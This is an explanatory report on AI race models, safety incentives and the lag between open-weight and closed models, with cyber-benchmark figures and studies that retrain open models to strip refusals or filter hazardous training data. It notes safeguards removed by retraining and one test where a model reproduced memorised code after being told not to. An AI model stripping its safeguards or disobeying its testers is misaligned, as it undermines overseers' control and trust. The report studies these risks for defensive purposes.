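If each team knows its own capability but not the others', a strong team can afford more caution because it will probably win anyway. It chooses

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. In the two-team example this is *x*/2. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 67%. The general formula for the risk is

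1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1))

as long as µ is below *en* − *e* + 1, and (*en* − *e* + 1)^*n*/((*n* + 1)µ^*n*) above that.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. To overtake the leader, the runner-up has to set its safety more than Δ below the leader's, which gives it a payoff of just under *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. These are equal when

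*s* = Δ/*e*,

so the leader can be this safe and no safer without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster. The average gap between two teams is µ/3, which in the example again gives a 67% risk overall. For any number of teams the risk is

1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1))

when µ is no more than *e*. For larger µ, the formula has an extra term, + (µ − *e*)^(*n*+1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)µ^*n*).

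These formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, *e* can be high without a profit motive, as it would be between two charities that deeply distrust each other. But a profit motive can raise *e*. If a company would go bankrupt whether it lost the race or caused a disaster, its shareholders would lose the same amount of money either way, which corresponds to *e* = 1. A profit motive can also lower *e*, because a company that owned shares in its rival would mind losing less.

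When capabilities are unknown or public, extra teams always raise the risk unless it is zero. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, extra teams can lower the risk because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own. In the table, complete ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge. But a company cannot forget how good its own models are, so its practical choice is whether to publish its results or keep them private, and either can be safer. Publishing cuts the risk from 56% to 42% in the second row and raises it from 33% to 42% in the third.

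This result is about openness about capabilities, such as publishing test scores or demonstrating an unreleased model. Publishing weights or methods would change what the teams can do as well as what they know. If sharing made the teams' capabilities more alike, the leader would have less room for caution, as Bostrom later argued in his paper on openness. But Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing technology among the ways to build trust, which would lower *e*.

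A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* questioned the assumption that safety always slows a team down, since an AI may need some safety to be effective in the real world. This is true of faults that users notice every day, but a catastrophic fault that occurs once in a million uses would hardly affect a product's performance before the disaster.

### Later models that change the result

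In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They model two states with scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, and the first wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 2 and a 99% chance when *m* is 50. Cutting corners achieves little when luck matters a lot, so states usually take fewer risks at low *m*. In an example with enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. At that value, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Below it, states that know they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the extra danger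 when they find that they are close.

Whether AI companies should publish their capabilities therefore depends partly on how reliably a small lead wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a small lead to win reliably when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, as AGI would be if it came from scaling up today's models. A small lead would win less reliably if AGI needed an idea nobody has had yet.

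Their historical examples suggest that knowing more about a rival's progress can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented that build-up. But the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in 1957 was public, and it made President Eisenhower speed up an American satellite programme that he had treated as a low priority. The authors chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it.

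In the 2013 race, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Another version, which applies more directly to companies that all have models in use, lets the loser's AI cause one too. Each team's caution then protects everybody but lowers only that team's chance of winning, so teams choose less of it. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula, this change cuts the safety level by up to half when nobody knows any team's capability, enmity is 1 and both sides contribute equally to the danger.

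In a model by Stafford and colleagues, successful safety research can lead rivals to take greater risks. Two rivals learn about a technology over time. In each period, a rival can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or, if it knows enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. In one example, with enmity set at 0.3, the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster per attempt. If the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20%, both rivals can hold back at first and use only the weaker version if they draw level. If the risk is below about 17%, they use the most powerful version at every stage. Safety research that cuts the most powerful version's risk from 21% to 16% can therefore lead level rivals to use it instead of the weaker version, which raises the risk they take from 5% to 16%.

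This effect, *risk compensation*, disappears once the rivals are already using the powerful version, because any further safety improvement then lowers the total risk. Bitter rivals reach that point sooner. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes withhold partial safety results until the results make a large difference, or work on the safety of a less powerful version. This advice qualifies Bostrom's case for publishing safety methods, but it is hard to follow because nobody knows how much risk would make an AI company hold back.

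Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race can be safer than an unequal one. They compare it to the end of a footrace, where runners who are level have little reason to cheat if they may get caught, and runners who are far behind give up. A runner who is somewhat behind can win by cheating, and may do so if losing is bad enough. Publishing a model could therefore make the race safer if it helps a developer that is somewhat behind draw level with the leader. It could also make the race more dangerous, by bringing a developer that had no hope of winning close enough to risk cutting corners. The second effect seems more likely if published models stay some months behind the frontier.

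*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a more selective kind of sharing than open release, in which the leader gives the laggard some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. A developer that publishes its weights can no longer offer them in exchange for such an agreement.

None of these papers measures µ, decisiveness or enmity for real AI companies, so the percentages are not forecasts.

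### What could reward safety

Courts can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, which gives it a reason to prevent that harm. But a company worth $200 billion would still have too little at stake in a $2 trillion accident, and nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone. A reader replying to Bostrom on LessWrong suggested holding companies liable for very large sums after near misses and requiring them to insure against damages they could not afford. An insurer would have its own money at risk, and therefore a reason to inspect the company. However, insurers can also go bankrupt, and they would have hardly any past cases to use in setting prices.

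Competition can also favour safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) lists ways it might set off a "race to the top": companies may examine each other's systems for faults, publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its customers' data, but it has much less reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help a stranger design a virus, because the bank would bear hardly any of that harm. The developer's reputation could suffer, but only if people traced the virus back to its model.

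Defenders of commercial development also argue that revenue pays for safety research. The strongest models are expensive, and someone has to build them before researchers can study them. Whether this makes AGI safer depends on how a company divides its money. If revenue pays for one new safety researcher and ten people making the model more powerful, safety may still fall behind. One of Bostrom's readers proposed that regulators make sure most of the investment in such companies goes into safety research instead of enriching shareholders. A company under that rule could plausibly claim that its profits help safety, but a rival not bound by it could spend all its money on developing AGI faster.

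Taking AI away from companies would not remove bad incentives. Another reader told Bostrom that profit can corrupt the people inside a company through "selection, persuasion, or coercion", and gave tobacco and fossil fuels as the classic cases. Bostrom replied that government officials, heads of university departments and executives of charities also misuse their positions for personal or factional ends. He thought comparing corruption statistics would do little to settle the question, and that the answer might depend on how much one trusts the particular people likely to be in charge.

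Governments have also taken great risks without any profit motive. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the anthrax that escaped from the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1979 and killed people in Sverdlovsk. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, working on the American atomic bomb, calculated that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues later found flaws in his calculations, but according to Stafford and colleagues the physicists kept worrying until the first test, in July 1945. The United States had started the project out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

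### One Western project or several

If competition is the problem, governments could merge the competing developers. Forethought's paper, which it calls a rough research note, considers what would happen if the West had a single AGI project. Western companies would no longer race each other, though teams inside the project might. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western computing power could increase the American lead and leave more time to pause before the most dangerous step. But China might merge its own projects in response, or blockade Taiwan to slow the Americans down. Bureaucracy could also slow the project enough to cancel this gain. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause.

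In the race model, the effect of merging Western teams depends heavily on the Chinese reaction. With four Western teams and a Chinese one, µ = 1, enmity of 0.5 and public capabilities, merging the Western teams into one lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42% if nothing else changes. If the merger also raises enmity to 1, the chance stays at 67%.

Forethought's main worry is that a single project would concentrate power. Companies that compete for customers have to sell good systems at low prices, which gives the rest of the world access to powerful AI. A single project could keep its best systems to itself. It would also work more closely with the government, and fewer outside experts would be able to notice if somebody built a secret loyalty into its AI. The project's designers could let many companies adapt and sell its models, or limit the project's right to lobby and buy media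 companies. But the project could abandon these policies more easily than a company could stop serving its customers.

A merger might make the models harder to steal, since there would be fewer security systems that thieves could breach and more money to spend on security. It would also give thieves a stronger motive, and a large enough project would have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this conclusion is very uncertain. It prefers to work on measures that would help whether there is one project or several.

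Forethought's conclusion relies on governments being able to control the race between Western companies, which it considers "pretty feasible". Somebody who expects weak regulation and a high risk of losing control of AI could accept Forethought's whole account of power and still want a merger. The protection that comes from having several companies also depends on them selling their best systems. If AI improves fast enough, the leading company may gain more by using its strongest model for its own research than by selling it, and customers would then get a weaker one.

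### Selling shares in AGI to the world

Bostrom's 2025 working paper is about who owns the developers. Under its "open global investment" model, one or more companies develop AGI, people and governments worldwide can buy shares in them, and the host government regulates the companies. "Open" refers to the shares, so a company could still keep its weights secret. Bostrom thinks today's arrangements are already fairly close to this model. He offers it mainly for comparison with other proposals and takes no position on whether there should be one company or several.

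Part of the argument for Bostrom's scheme is that it could reduce racing. A country that owns part of the leading company gains something if that company wins, so it has less reason to race against the company or sabotage it. This corresponds to a lower *e* in the race model, which Bostrom cites when making the argument. In one version of the scheme, a single foreign country could own up to about 20% of the company. Bostrom doesn't expect this to make America's rivals give up their own projects at present, but thinks it might make those projects less urgent or smaller.

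He also argues that worldwide share ownership would be fairer than an American government project, which would leave out 95.8% of humanity. He compares their *Gini coefficients*, which are 0 when everyone has an equal share and close to 1 when one person has everything. Worldwide share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92, while an American project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake.

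But receiving part of the profits doesn't necessarily bring control. In Bostrom's example, one class of shares has one vote each and another, partly for founders, has 1,000 votes each. If the founders' 1,000-vote shares made up 1% of all shares and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. He says both profits and votes should ideally be widely distributed, but founders have little reason to agree to that.

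Some readers objected to the windfall for founders and early investors. One said they had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation to avoid contributing to the risk, and did not want to reward people who had invested. Bostrom answered that governments could tax extreme gains, for example with an extra 10% on gains above a trillion dollars.

Foreign investors would also need to trust the host country. Bostrom thinks American property law would protect them better than a treaty. Britain helped build the atomic bomb under wartime agreements that promised continued cooperation, but Congress ended that cooperation in 1946. Foreign shareholders can sue in American courts, and the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property. But American presidents have frozen foreign assets in national security crises, as Bostrom acknowledges, and a Chinese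 shareholder would most need the protection during a crisis over AGI.

Bostrom points out that under his model either the company or the government can stop a dangerous system, whereas in a government project only the government can. He concedes that with several companies, one may build what another has refused to build. He also wants political and economic elites to own shares so that they will oppose any attempt to seize the company, but these people would lose money if the government delayed a product for a year of safety tests. One of his readers warned that Anthropic's investors already face this problem, because supporting a regulation that lowers the company's value would cost them a great deal. Bostrom's scheme could therefore ease the race between countries while giving more of the people who write the rules a financial reason to keep them loose.

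## How soon open models match closed ones

How much a leading company's head start helps defenders, and the danger that the company will abuse it, both depend on how long it lasts. Most of researchers' recent estimates are between three and seven months.

### How researchers measure the delay

The simplest way to measure the delay is to choose a score on a test and count the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open-weight model to do so. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* does this with an index that combines several hard tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on it in June 2026, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level. By then the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The delay therefore shows how long ago a closed model reached the open model's level, but leaves out how much better the newest closed model is.

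The research organisation Epoch AI has its own similar index, built from many *benchmarks* (standard tests for AI models). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The average delay was four months, compared with three months in Epoch's previous estimate, which covered January 2023 to October 2025.

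The measured delay depends on what counts as "clearly better". Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, so by score alone K2.6 had not yet caught up. But both scores are uncertain, ranging from roughly 148 to 159 for K2.6 and 151 to 161 for Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and treats an open model as level if it comes out ahead at least 5% of the time. This rule favours open models. When Epoch required a strictly higher score instead, the average delay rose to six months.

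A daily average of the delay also includes the wait between releases. Suppose a new open model appears every two months and is three months behind on the day it comes out. The delay grows to five months just before the next release, so it averages four. Comparing only release dates would give three months.

### Why the estimates differ

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open models on cybersecurity in July 2026. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models in simulated company networks. One requires an attack of 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months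 older.

AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence, because it has fewer of them and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the other open model, was five months behind on the short tasks. In the simulated network, it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. AISI's overall figure of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

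The Decoder reports a separate estimate by Lyptus Research, based on 291 hacking tasks, that open models are about 5.7 months behind closed ones. Lyptus also measured how long the tasks would take a human, and by that measure the length of task the best models can handle has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024. If open models follow the same trend, they can handle attacks about half as long as the best closed models can.

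Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its assessment of the model on 17 September. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports CAISI's estimate that the model is around four months behind leading US systems. In October, Epoch AI put it six to seven months behind on a combination of cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Epoch's research summary page, *Open-weight models*.

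| Estimate | What the models did | Open model | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many general benchmarks | Best available each day | 4 (or 6 under the stricter rule) |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 291 hacking tasks | Open models generally | 5.7 |
| CAISI, September 2026 | Cyber tasks | GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
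| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Combined cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The two estimates of GLM-5.3's delay, four months and six or seven months, are closer than they look. Four months before August is April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. AISI counts these among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has observed, and Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. Six or seven months before August is January or February, before the jump. If both estimates are measured back from GLM-5.3's release, they differ on whether it has made that jump. When closed models improve in jumps, a small difference in an open model's score can change the estimated delay by months.

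The estimates also disagree about whether the gap is narrowing. AISI measured a delay of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. It has widened by a month on Epoch's general index. Both can be true if open developers have concentrated on coding and hacking.

### What benchmarks miss

Developers can train a model to do well on a published test. Epoch says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. On that basis, Epoch's estimate of four months could be nearly eight. But the post adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap. Researchers who want to keep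 their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a host's mistakes can make a model look worse than it is.

Epoch also leaves out models that have too few public scores, and closed companies do not always release their best models. If companies keep new abilities to themselves for three to nine months, the estimate in the post on secret AGI projects, members of the public using the best open model would be seven to thirteen months behind the company's own staff. This longer delay is the relevant one for anyone worried about a small group seizing power.

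Results also depend on how much computing testers allow. In Lyptus's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take a human 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with a limit of ten million. AISI probably underestimates the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Its simulated networks also have no active defenders, so both open and closed models look more dangerous than they would be against a well-protected company.

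Even an accurate score can be a poor measure of a model's usefulness. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement over it in January 2025. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are different because they can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. If they are right, open models have gained more in practical use than a steady lag of a few months behind closed models suggests.

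### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

The best-documented case of an open model approaching a dangerous closed one began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis from Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), calls Mythos Preview the first AI model that could build sophisticated *exploits* from start to finish on its own. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in software to break into a system. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

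Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would release the weights about two weeks later. They came out in late August, a little under five months after Anthropic's announcement. During the delay, Z.ai tested the model's safety and gave selected security partners access to it. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* lists the protections Z.ai said it had added, including screening risky requests and training the model to refuse malicious tasks. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Z.ai's restrictions were temporary. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models.

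Anthropic published its comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on 29 September. One test used known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The difference is small enough to be due to chance. On an internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives 6% for Mythos Preview and 0% for two other open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. GLM-5.2 had not succeeded on these tasks either. GLM-5.3's lead over the other open models is more informative than its gap with Mythos Preview, though it rests on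 only four successes. Fasano and colleagues also found GLM-5.3's safeguards weak and easy to remove.

Anthropic sells closed models, so it has the commercial interest that its critics point to, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company is considering a stock market listing. But a company gains nothing commercially by telling customers that a free model nearly equals one it considered too dangerous to sell. Outsiders can repeat the Chrome test, which Carnegie Mellon University developed, but they have to take Anthropic's word for the results of its internal test.

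Z.ai had the opposite incentive, but its figures were in one respect more modest. It reported that GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model, at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but well behind at turning them into attacks (54.4% against 78.0% on the Chrome test). In six hours, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Nobody had independently verified these results when CNA reported them. They don't contradict Anthropic's, because Z.ai compared its model with a newer rival and its Chrome score gives credit for partial progress towards an exploit, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits.

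The US government's assessment fits both accounts. NIST described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far, but behind the leading US systems. In October the security company Irregular published independent tests in which GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 sometimes reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory after being told not to, so tests that count only successes may overstate its skill.

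Together, the tests support Anthropic's claim that within five months an open model had come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. They don't show that open models had caught up with the closed models of August, and Z.ai's own figures suggest they hadn't.

### What shortens or lengthens the delay

In *distillation*, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger model, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many questions, collects the answers, and uses them as examples in post-training. The student learns to produce similar answers without the developer having to work out how the teacher acquired the skill. This shortens the delay, but the student still trails the teacher because nobody can collect answers from a model before getting access to it. If collecting answers takes a month, and training and testing take two more, the student will be at least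 three months behind on anything it learns this way.

Distillation also transfers only what the teacher's answers contain. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* placed the model significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain this. One plausible reason is that closed models refuse many requests for exploits, so a developer who copies their answers gets few examples of that skill. A closed company can delay open models further by keeping its own model from the public or, as in the Anthropic policy that Konwinski criticised, by giving worse answers to customers who seem to be training a competitor.

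GLM-5.3 shows the limits of that strategy. Few outsiders could query Mythos Preview, yet Z.ai came close to matching it within months. Z.ai says it took the base model of GLM-5.2 and trained it for longer in more varied practice environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the training included cyber tasks in controlled conditions. In this kind of training, called *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task, a program checks whether the attempt worked, and the training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The developer needs a lot of compute and tasks that a program can check, but doesn't need another model to imitate. Z.ai may still have used other models' outputs at some stage.

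Chip shortages, however, slow China's open models. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, argues that China lacks the most advanced chips and the quantities of data that a competitive frontier model needs. The training figures partly support him. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ calculations and training GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it labels the second figure speculative. By these estimates, V4-Pro used about a seventh as much computing as GPT-5, a closed model released eight months earlier, yet it was only five months behind the best closed models on AISI's short tasks.

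Repeating a result usually costs less than achieving it first, because the follower knows it is possible and often knows roughly how to do it. A shortage of chips may therefore keep open developers some months behind closed ones without widening the gap. This could change if a new ability required a training run that no open developer could afford. The delay would then last until chips became cheap enough or someone found a more efficient method, which could take years. AGI might require such a run, but there is not enough evidence yet to tell.

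The delay also depends on a few companies continuing to publish their models' weights. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through their developers' services, although both companies had published the weights of many earlier models. If Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek also withheld the weights of their new models, the best open model would stop improving, even if all three companies kept pace with the frontier in private.

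### What a few months are worth

A head start on finding software flaws is useful only if repairs reach users before attackers get the same ability. Suppose that finding and repairing a flaw takes two months, and that each month after that, half of the computers still at risk install the repair. If an open model with the same ability arrives after four months, 25% of the computers are still vulnerable. If it arrives after seven, about 3% are. These rates are invented, but they show why the difference between a four-month and a seven-month delay matters.

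Security fixes can help attackers. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Anyone can read Firefox's code, so a fix shows where the flaw was. Defenders who used their head start to find thousands of flaws would also have to install fixes on users' machines sooner after writing them.

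A head start for selected defenders leaves out everyone else. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project may have had no access to Mythos Preview, and would have had to wait for a comparable tool until GLM-5.3 was released, when criminals could download it too. Z.ai argued at the launch that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and smaller security teams. It promised to audit selected open-source projects and give their developers access to its model for defensive work. Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders. But a small team may be slower than an attacker to use the tool, and the people who run the team's software may be even slower to update it.

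An article in Lawfare argues that such models cannot be kept from criminals. It recommends that governments put less effort into restricting models and more into securing their own and companies' systems, on the assumption that everyone will eventually have a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk. AISI draws a similar practical conclusion from its own measurements, that defenders have little time to prepare. Whether governments should also require safety tests before a release is a separate question, since better security would be worth having either way.

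The same delay of a few months would help much less against a biological threat, for which Amodei expects defences to take years. If they took three years, a six-month delay would cover a sixth of that time. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities, so the delay for biological skills could be shorter or longer than six months. Controlled tests can show whether open models help people with biological work at all.

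If AI improves faster, a model that stays the same number of months behind the leader falls further behind in ability. The length of tasks that leading models can handle doubles about every six months, so a model six months behind can handle tasks about half as long. If AI research were largely automated and the doubling time fell to one month, the same delay would equal six doublings, and the model could handle tasks only one sixty-fourth as long.

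## Controlled tests of misuse and of safeguards in open models

Developers of open models have mostly tested the release version by measuring how often it refuses dangerous requests. Those results are little help in predicting what someone could do with the model after retraining it to remove the refusals.

### The worst that gpt-oss could become

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a hostile user could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the study. The researchers trained copies of the model further to stop them refusing requests and to make them as good as possible at biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker who was technically skilled and could spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.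 OpenAI did not release the retrained copies.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to find out whether anyone could retrain gpt-oss to reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. It also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

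To answer the first question, Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the two were about equal on average. The retrained model answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach High in biology or hacking.

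The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. No version of gpt-oss scored better than o3, and no model, including o3, completed any of the five simulated networks without hints. The models failed mostly because they managed their time badly, struggled with their tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. Developers can fix these general weaknesses without trying to make a model better at hacking. Open models have since come within months of closed ones on AISI's cyber tests, so the 2025 hacking result is badly out of date.

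For the second question, OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open models that people could already download: DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the best of the four at biology, but often only slightly. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the gpt-oss version that OpenAI planned to release. This comparison measures marginal risk. Somebody looking for help with a weapon in August 2025 could have used one of the other three models even if OpenAI had not released gpt-oss, so the release added at most the difference between gpt-oss and the best of them.

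Wallace and colleagues compared a retrained, worst-case version of gpt-oss with other open models that they had not retrained. This comparison overstates how much risk gpt-oss added, which supports their conclusion that the marginal risk was small.

The comparison with o3 is harder to interpret as a measure of marginal risk. For biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 that refused nothing, to represent an attacker who gets past every safeguard. But if o3's safeguards stop most would-be attackers in practice, a slightly weaker model without safeguards still gives those people help that o3 would not have given them.

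Like Bengio and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can accumulate over many releases. They recommend that developers consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk. They also expect that even small open models could reach the High capability threshold if progress continues at a similar pace.

Repeating the comparison with 2026 models would require retraining all the open models with similar effort. It would also require testing the best closed model both with its refusals switched off and as customers get it, to show how much the safeguards contribute. In July, US and UK government testers did part of this for hacking. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 did not manage to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious kind of break-in, on any of 41 tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off,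 did so on an average of 20.

The testers would also need to state which attacker they were imitating. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing attackers by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. A funded team with a year to work may be able to do harm with a model that a lone amateur could not misuse in a weekend. Ideally, someone other than the developer would run the study, because a developer may want to release the model it is judging, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But outsiders would struggle to match OpenAI's training methods, and retraining Kimi K3 would probably cost far more than retraining gpt-oss because it has more than 20 times as many weights.

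### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Retraining is dangerous partly because it can bring out knowledge that a model has but does not normally reveal. A developer could try to prevent this by leaving dangerous material out of the model's original training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats.

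The stronger filter used a list of terms typical of research that could help someone make a biological weapon. It removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8.4% of those in the main stage of training, including a lot of harmless biology. In a milder version, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents for the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless, which cut the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5%. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

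O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, compared with 25% for random guessing among four answers, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a second format, where the model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, reasoning and reading.

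The filtered models' gap in knowledge also persisted through up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, where a *step* is one round of adjustments to the weights. Retraining on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge either. Earlier protections, which developers add after the main training, have consistently failed within several hundred steps.

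Ten thousand steps is still not much retraining, since the 300 million tokens were less than a thousandth of the text used to train the models. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, and they think good data would be the larger obstacle. The collection of biology papers they used for retraining belongs to a set of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make, and it contains only fairly harmless material. Dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. But a state weapons programme would already have experts who could do it, so filtering protects best against people with little money or expertise.

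OpenAI had tried something milder with gpt-oss, filtering out some hazardous text and roughly halving several collections of biology data. But Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. A plausible explanation is that the same facts appear in many documents. If 20 documents explain a technique and a developer removes ten, the model can still learn it from the other ten.

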